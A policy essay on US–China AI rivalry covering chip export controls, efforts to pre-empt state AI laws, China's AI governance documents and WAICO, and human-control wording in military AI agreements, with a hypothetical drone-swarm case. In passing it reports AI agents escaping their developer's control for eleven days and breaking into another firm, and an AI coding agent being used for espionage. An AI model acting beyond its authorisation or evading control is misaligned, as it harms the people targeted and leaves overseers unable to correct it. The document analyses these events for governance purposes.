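Chip policy has gone back and forth. After the first broad controls of October 2022, the Biden administration kept adding to the list of restricted chips, machines and Chinese firms, ending with a rule meant to govern where in the world advanced chips could go. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how the Trump administration then banned exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed that chip for China to satisfy the earlier limits, and it is useful mainly for running finished models. The administration withdrew Biden's worldwide rule in May and decided in July to resume some Nvidia sales to China.

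The article's author, Paul Triolo, thinks the controls have done more harm than good. They cost American chip firms money, and China retaliated by restricting minerals that foreign factories need. In his view, the controls have also blocked any international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China. He probably overstates this, since the two governments have kept talking about AI incidents. But the retaliation suggests that Beijing's bargaining power was another reason for loosening the controls.

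Ball found the June letter "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on advanced chip exports to China while shutting close allies out of an American model. The two decisions are consistent if Washington is racing for adoption rather than superintelligence and also wants to guard the most dangerous American software.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, does not announce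 a pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

This request went further than the June letter because it covered research as well as release. It could protect everyone who relies on the affected codes, but it could also preserve an American advantage, since an agency that breaks foreign codes can use an unpublished weakness. Fear of a rival can also be a reason to continue the research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

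### Cause or pretext

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without one the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but Congress did not enact it. That December Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order aimed to ensure that the country "wins the AI race," according to the law firm DWT (2025), which also lists the administration's complaints about state laws, starting with the "patchwork" of different rules.

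AI companies would object to a patchwork of rules even without a rivalry with China. Lobbying and a general dislike of regulation would have produced much the same text, so we can learn little from the order about the influence of that rivalry. Some other episodes are more informative.

| What the government did | Fear of foreign rivals | Company lobbying | General dislike of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
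| Tried to stop state AI laws | Predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Cancelled the May draft and shortened the review | Predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Resumed chip sales to China | Predicts it only if the race is for adoption | Predicts it, since Nvidia wanted the sales | Predicts it |
| Restricted Anthropic's models in June | Predicts it | Does not predict it | Does not predict it |
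| Asked for a pause in cryptography research | Predicts it | Does not predict it | Does not predict it |

The best evidence that officials really fear foreign rivals thus comes from the cases in which they restrained AI. Where they removed or weakened rules, the other two explanations work just as well, so the amount of deregulation does not show how strong the fear is. The fear may still be sincere in those cases, since officials who hold it may also be lobbied.

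Rivalry with China evidently does not by itself determine whether a government regulates AI more or less, as the change of president shows. Biden's officials feared China's progress enough to build most of the chip controls, but they also issued safety rules. Trump faced the same rival and revoked those rules in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington that same month by releasing a strong model, but this cannot explain the decision, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024.

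The administration objects to particular kinds of rule, so a general dislike of regulation does not fully explain its position either. Trump has added demands of his own. Hegseth's strategy makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, and an earlier order bars agencies from using models with certain ideological biases. These demands give developers extra work without speeding them up.

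The most direct evidence that could further separate the explanations would be a record of who objected to the draft before 21 May, in what order, and what each of them said about China. If the objections followed an intelligence assessment warning that 90-day reviews would let Chinese laboratories catch up, fear of China probably contributed to the outcome. If the objections came from companies and officials mentioned China only when they prepared a public explanation, the references to China were probably a justification rather than a cause.

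Researchers could also compare AI with industries in which China is not a serious competitor. If the same administration cut rules there at the same rate, rivalry with China would add little to the explanation for the cuts in AI. Within AI, researchers could check whether officials mostly removed rules that slowed developers down, or also removed rules that only added expense or caused embarrassment. Diplomacy may offer a third test. If Washington and Beijing agreed to the same safety rules and each could verify the other's compliance, an official who had opposed the rules only because of China would drop the objection.

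Rivalry with China can also change votes when lobbyists use it as a pretext. A senator who would never vote to raise Nvidia's profits might vote to beat China, and a lobbyist who knows this will talk about China even if the motive is money. The ten-year ban on state laws shows that this does not always work. A pollster could measure how often it does by giving comparable groups of legislators or their staff the same bill, with and without a reference to a Chinese lead.

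### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that resembles an experiment on how people reason when the rivalry becomes acute. Participants joined a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, discussed options their staffs presented, and recommended a course of action to the president.

The crisis began when American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

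Participants had to decide how much of this to believe. The Chinese timetable depended on technical assumptions, and the American company had an obvious interest in its own announcement. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI was real, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. (Sam Altman's reported warning about China in 2017 had put real officials in a similar position.)

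Participants' recommendations followed from their answers. Those who thought the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage over the second wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American developers but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

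People who received the same intelligence reports chose differently depending on whether they thought losing to China or losing control of AI would be worse, which is roughly what the race models assume about governments. The exercise supports the idea that beliefs about the stakes drive the choice, and it counts against the idea that news of a Chinese programme leads everyone to race. The published summary does not include the number of participants who held each view, so it cannot show which side would win an argument in the real Situation Room.

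Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A new power station would speed up American AI development without removing any safety tests. But faster development would give laboratories more to test, and access to classified data would make any later theft or break-in more damaging.

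No lobbyists took part in RAND's simulated meeting, so the pressure for speed there did not come from a company's campaign, although participants may have absorbed the industry's story beforehand. This makes the exercise useful for judging whether competition with China is a cause of the push for speed or a pretext for it. But all six runs began with the Chinese programme, so they cannot show what participants would have recommended without it. If RAND gave another group only the American company's request, the difference between the two sets of recommendations would give a first estimate of the Chinese programme's effect.

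## What China says and does about speed and control

No published Chinese plan is known to contain a crash programme for AGI like the one in RAND's exercise. Since 2017 the Chinese government has promised both to lead in AI and to keep it controllable, but it has used "control" to mean several things.

### What the documents promise

When the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in theory. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) for other governments. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) and revised it a year later. In July 2025, the state news agency Xinhua published the text of *China's Action Plan for Global Governance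 of Artificial Intelligence*. That October, the Communist Party's leaders published their recommendations for the current five-year plan, the fifteenth, which runs to 2030. Xi Jinping set out his views in the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, given in Shanghai in July 2026.

| Document | On leading | On control | What control mainly means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | "build China's first-mover advantage" | "safe, reliable, and controllable development" | Managing AI's effects on society |
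| Governance initiative, 2023 | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | "AI always remains under human control" | Technical control by developers |
| Safety framework, revised 2025 | Concerned with risks, not leadership | "humans retain the final decision-making authority" | Technical control, along with control of content |
| Action plan, July 2025 | AI as "an international public good" | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | Stated only in general terms |
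| Recommendations for the five-year plan, October 2025 | A leading position in industrial uses of AI | Better laws, application norms and ethical rules | State authority over companies |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI that "gallops with both speed and stability" | "forestall loss of control" | Technical control and state authority |

In 2017 the State Council worried more about jobs, privacy and social stability than about machines that disobey. It also saw AI as a tool for controlling people. It expected AI systems to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which would help the government maintain stability.

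China's 2024 AI safety framework listed loss of control over AI as an extreme scenario, at the end of its indirect risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). In the 2025 revision, loss of control comes first in an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the revision recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

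In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. They distinguish two senses of the term: a system stops working by its rules or as people wish, or people can no longer manage the system. OpenAI's agents were out of control in the first sense in July 2026, and for eleven days the company was also unable to manage them.

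According to Rebecca Arcesati, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi's speech that month contains his first known public reference to loss of control of AI specifically. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broader idea of control, in which people keep their own judgment and power as machines take over more work. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches. She thinks it has moved up because Chinese models are now close to the frontier.

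### An organization for countries without frontier AI

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more had joined by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO* (2026). The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organization is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

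Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian AI. Members are to promote safe AI and address its risks together, but the organization's listed functions mostly concern development: matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. They do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what they may build.

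The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, with two thirds of the members present. If all 29 founders ratify, 20 make a quorum and 14 votes can carry a decision, but if only three ratify, two governments would be enough. Companies may help fund the organization if its Council agrees, so a firm that sells AI could fund a body that coordinates AI standards. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort the organization's purposes.

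Most members want access to technology they cannot build. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race". In his speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. The training offer is modest, since even if all the places went to WAICO's 36 other members, each would get fewer than 30 a year.

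Some members also fear that safety rules will limit their access to AI. In September Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and in the same speech he called for human control over AI. Roytburg interprets the line as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. China benefits from such speeches, but Pakistan has its own reasons for making them, since it has no frontier laboratory to protect.

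Kendra Schaefer, another DigiChina contributor, thinks the organization could make developing countries dependent on Chinese AI. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not been very successful, and she wants to see a wider range of members before she believes this one will succeed.

### Rules that bind developers

China regulates chatbots more tightly than the United States does, mainly because of what they might tell the public. Sheehan and Singer find that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment, which delayed Baidu's Ernie. In 2024 TC260 told developers to test their models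 with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and ensure that at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers were acceptable.

The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. Some of the worst failures of control could happen during this internal development or use, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. If a Chinese company's agents broke into another firm during an internal test, prosecutors could use ordinary hacking laws, but the 2023 rules would not have required the company to check for such behaviour beforehand.

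The safety framework does address this danger, but it is voluntary, though it may not stay that way for long. Within four months of the first version, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second version it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. In July 2026, however, Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to bring more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

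Beijing has a political reason to regulate uncontrolled AI, because a system that escapes human control would also be outside the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer judge that, for now, China gives more weight to the opportunities of AI than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its testing for frontier risks lags behind America's.

### Commanders and machines

Chinese strategists call the next form of war "intelligentized". They expect AI to become part of everything from reconnaissance to planning and weapons, as engines and later computer networks did. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi told the Party Congress in 2022 that the armed forces should speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

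Chinese military writers disagree about how much human commanders would still do. Elsa Kania, an American specialist who surveyed their work in 2017, found some who expected a battlefield "singularity", after which combat would move too fast for human minds to follow. Robert Work described the same pressure from the American side. But the Chinese armed forces' newspaper argued in December 2024 that AI should support commanders, not replace them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI and found many authors worried that such systems could not be trusted and might accidentally escalate a crisis.

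Chinese political doctrine gives reasons both to keep people in charge and to replace some of them. The Party "commands the gun", in Mao's phrase, so a weapon that acts on its own is a political problem as well as a technical one. But the military press has complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who, among other things, cannot judge a situation or make an operational decision. That makes software that decides for them attractive. "Human control" could then mean that a few leaders in Beijing keep firm control of the war while officers at the front exercise less judgment.

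In the 2023 initiative, China's Foreign Ministry called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI. It is hard for outsiders to check whether China's own armed forces do this, because they publish no measure of how often a commander can overrule a machine. WAICO does not address the question because its remit is civilian.

### Money, and models given away

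The 2017 plan's numerical targets were for the size of China's core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In July 2026 Xi valued the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. If the two figures count the same companies, China reached its 2030 target about four years early.

A national AI fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion). The state's third chip fund, from 2024, is nearly six times as large, which suggests that much of the government's spending on "controllable" AI goes to self-reliance in chips. Local governments and state companies also contribute money. At the Shanghai conference, officials announced 32 local AI projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

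None of these funds comes near RAND's hypothetical $200 billion. Private spending is larger, as it is in the United States. In February 2025 Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. American plans are bigger still. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for data centres in January 2025, though *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that spending has lagged well behind.

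Leading Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Moonshot AI timed its announcement of Kimi K3, a model powerful enough to alarm policymakers in Washington, to coincide with the conference where Xi praised open source. Schaefer thinks Xi sees a rare chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology while America offers few cheap open models. She adds that the policy is becoming harder to sustain, because large models cost so much to train that companies want to charge for them, and because more capable models can do more harm once released.

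Open weights are difficult to reconcile with Beijing's promises of control. A developer can use a circuit breaker to shut off a model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. TC260 acknowledged part of the problem in 2025 when it warned that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models". It proposed better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Arcesati mentions press reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or fear of losing know-how.

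### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China would be "racing" if it were trying to build superintelligence before the United States and accepting fewer precautions to do so. Most of the public evidence suggests that it is not. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 sets targets for use, with smart devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Party's recommendations for the five-year plan also stress industrial applications. The 2017 plan refers to a first-mover advantage and the "commanding heights" of technology, but it links them to a broad industrial lead that includes robots and medicine, rather than to a single decisive machine.

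China's open release of AI models, like American chip sales, is evidence against security competition because it gives the rival valuable technology. It is weaker evidence against rivalry in general, because a country that is behind can hurt the leader by giving away what the leader sells. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its cheap open model.

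Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared. They limit their judgment to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public", and they cite a report that Chinese discussion of superintelligence is growing. The best-known example is Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come but was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had also named AGI as his company's aim.

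These statements weaken the claim, associated with Ó hÉigeartaigh, that only American companies are racing. They are less useful as evidence about the Chinese state. Wu's company sells computing power, and a grand goal helps him justify building more of it, much as the Chinese threat helped American firms sell their services to Washington. His statements would be better evidence of a national race if the government gave Alibaba chips or money for that goal, or exempted it from testing to save time.

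The Chinese military's purchases show that it wants AI, but not that it wants superintelligence. In 2025 Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". But researchers at Georgetown examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024 and found many suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. Reuters later reported that military tenders in 2025 named DeepSeek's models. The armed forces can use an open model without its developer's help, so these tenders do not prove that DeepSeek works for them. Buying such models for planning or drones is also consistent with a race to adopt AI rather than to build superintelligence.

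Secrecy is the strongest reason for doubt. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a hidden laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, and that people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. China can evidently keep a large technical programme quiet for years. But a secret bid for superintelligence would need a great many chips, which China is short of, and the electricity to run them.

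How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely foreign intelligence would be to miss such a programme. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that one exists. If intelligence would miss it half the time, finding nothing should lower the suspicion to about 5 per cent. If intelligence would miss it nine times out of ten, the suspicion should fall only to about 9 per cent. Outsiders do not know which miss rate is closer to the truth, so the public record supports Rendall and colleagues' view of Chinese policy so far but doesn't rule out a hidden exception. The record is much stronger evidence that China is racing for adoption and self-reliance.

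### Concern or leverage

China may be calling for control out of real concern about AI, or to win allies and loosen American chip controls. The safety framework is good evidence of concern. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience was Chinese regulators and developers. The framework also lists technical standards, which would be of little use to a government that only wanted to impress foreigners.

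The diplomatic documents look more like bargaining. The Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative objected to "unilateral coercive measures". It was published in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls, and the Global Times, a Party newspaper, linked the two. In his 2026 speech, Xi followed the sentence on human control with an objection to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington that September.

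Dodge and Hochberg, who take the harshest view, argue that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it is behind, and that it intends to break rules that American courts would enforce in the United States. Their evidence is China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet cheating on arms treaties, none of which concerns AI. Beijing does enforce the AI rules it cares about, as the long wait for Ernie's release showed, so its compliance with AI arms control would probably depend on whether it cares about those rules.

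China's own conduct does not always match Xi's calls to prevent malicious use of AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into roughly four of them. The campaign is weaker evidence about how seriously China takes loss of control, since a state can spy with AI and still fear AI that nobody controls, and American agencies reportedly use AI in cyber operations too.

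The two explanations are compatible, and Lu thinks that a country seeking to lead has to take up the concerns of those it wants to lead. They do predict different conduct in some cases:

| Situation | If the concern is real | If the aim is allies and chips |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory tests dangerous agents internally | Binding rules cover the tests, including those of state and military laboratories | Rules cover public services and political content |
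| A strong open model fails a safety test | Regulators stop its release, even if China loses customers | The company releases it |
| WAICO sets its first budgets | Money goes to testing and incident reports as well as training | Nearly all of it promotes Chinese products |
| Washington lifts its chip controls | The calls for control continue and become more specific | They fade |

Washington has already tried a small version of the last case, when it began loosening its chip controls in July 2025. Beijing published its stronger safety framework in September 2025, and Xi made his first known public reference to loss of control of AI in July 2026. Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, so Beijing probably wanted more than access to American chips.

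## Human control in military AI agreements, and the exemptions for defence

WAICO, the organisation China launched in July 2026, covers only civilian AI, as do most binding AI rules elsewhere. For military AI, governments rely mainly on promises that people will stay in control of the use of force. The wording of these promises determines how much they require, and diplomats have argued over single words until 3:30 in the morning.

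### Two phrases

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, now uses it too. No treaty defines it, but most proposed definitions require the person who orders an attack to understand the weapon, know enough about where it will strike, and be able to intervene in time. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract definition in 2018. They argued that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people using it, and if at least one person understands what it can do and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

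The American standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually.

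The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although many news reports have implied that it does. A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when an operator selects the targets, "on the loop" when an operator can watch and halt the attack, and "out of the loop" when the weapon needs no operator to do either. The directive allows all three. It requires senior officials to review the most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary may waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

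Allies describe human control in other terms. The British government uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and Australia's coalition partners use three different wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No new text was publicly known by early December, so the latest public version is from January 2023. The law requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so Congress may learn of a change before the public does. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision under Biden, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new one because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

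### A swarm that a commander authorises once

Suppose a commander sends out 150 armed drones to destroy armoured vehicles in an area 20 kilometres across over the next six hours. The software has passed its tests, a lawyer has approved the plan, and recent pictures show no civilians nearby. The software then finds the vehicles, assigns a drone to each and attacks, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

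This swarm can satisfy the American standard because the commander decided how, when, where and why to use force. It also meets the directive's requirements that such a weapon stay within its limits of time and area, and that it stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

Four hours later, villagers start to flee in armoured carriers that soldiers have abandoned. The software recognises the vehicles but not the people inside, and the drones attack. The commander would have called off the strikes if anyone had known, so the swarm failed to respond to a reason that mattered to the person using it. A supervisor with a stop button might not have helped. If the drones make 150 attacks in ten minutes, the supervisor has four seconds for each one, which is enough time to halt the whole swarm but not to examine each target.

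The commander's defenders could reply that setting the limits was itself a form of control. That reply is stronger when the limits let the commander foresee what the weapons will do, which matters more than the number of approvals. If the commander had sent the same drones against warships on the open sea for ten minutes, the situation could hardly have changed, and a single authorisation might satisfy both phrases. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits of this kind on the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack.

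Approving every target does not guarantee control, because a person can approve a target based on bad information. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI helped select the school. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers working in parallel may have spent longer than that on each target, but the pace leaves doubt about how much they checked.

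The swarm also shows a gap in the American rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the unarmed scouts that find the vehicles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still read the directive as a rule about the drone that strikes, although the software that assigns the targets makes the lethal decision. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include the software. They also want American forces to experiment with autonomy at once, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

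The Senate's draft defence bill would make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. These would be useful improvements, but they are mostly features of the machine, and the swarm could still attack the villagers even if it had a stop button and a perfect log.

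### From The Hague to Shenzhen

Since 2023 governments have made several agreements on military AI, none of which limits in law what a state may build.

| Agreement | Parties | Commitment | Legal force and checking | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, without China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave | Not binding; no inspection | Any weapon that a state judges lawful |
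| REAIM, February 2026 | 45 states, without the United States or China | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons | Not binding; states choose what to share | Each state's choice of weapons and safeguards |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement; no checking | AI in warning and planning, and all conventional weapons |
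| UN talks, November 2026 | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | Legal form undecided; no checking yet | Everything, until states adopt a text |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by an American account | A human involved before any major military operation | Spoken only; no checking | Smaller operations, and individual attacks within a large one |

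The State Department published its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Its provision on deactivation comes closest to technical control, because it concerns systems that do something their operators did not intend. The February version also included a provision for states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. The November version omitted this provision, so the declaration that dozens of states endorsed contains nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

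The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's outcome document. More than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

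That third document, REAIM (2026), should have been the most practical, since it declared that the time had come "to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles. It calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, but it calls for states to share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security". On the day, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 and includes three nuclear powers (France, Britain and Pakistan) as well as Ukraine, which depends on drones in its war effort.

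Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The fall in the number of signatories is therefore not necessarily the effect of an arms race. RSIS doubts whether there will be another summit.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the pledge in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. It was narrower than a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, so a president could order a launch because of a false missile warning from an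 AI system without breaking their pledge.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the supporters of a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that some of these states were only open to a binding instrument.

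*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last nights of negotiation. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The majority kept making concessions, and by two o'clock on Saturday morning the text called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying that it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

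Løvold favours a treaty and qualifies much of the account of the closed-door talks with "reportedly". But JURIST reports the same outcome and the same main opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The diplomat's view has some merit, since the experts now have a deadline and a text to write. But the consensus rule remains, so Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028.

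Neither account lists China among the main opponents. China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but its working papers define the weapons to be banned very narrowly. The defining features include being impossible to stop once started and killing indiscriminately. A ban on such weapons would not cover the swarm if its operators could stop it.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva conference ended, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an understanding between Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the other, no "major military operation"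 should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would cover each strike by the swarm, while the second would cover only the human order that sent it out. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so no text can settle which version the two leaders meant. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would include a clerk who passes on an order. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

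Bessent added that the promise had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He apparently meant to reassure viewers that the rivalry would not undo the promise. His remark also shows that he did not understand the promise to require the United States to compete less.

### Where the law leaves defence out

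The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law on AI in any large economy, but Article 2(3) excludes systems that governments or companies market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a soldier or a private contractor runs the system. Because it covers only exclusive use, a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army must ensure that the civilian version meets the Act's requirements. A military system also comes back under the Act if an army moves it to police work. A general model such as GPT-6 Astra therefore remains subject to the Act even if soldiers use it, although the army's own use of the model is excluded.

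The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, states are "not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

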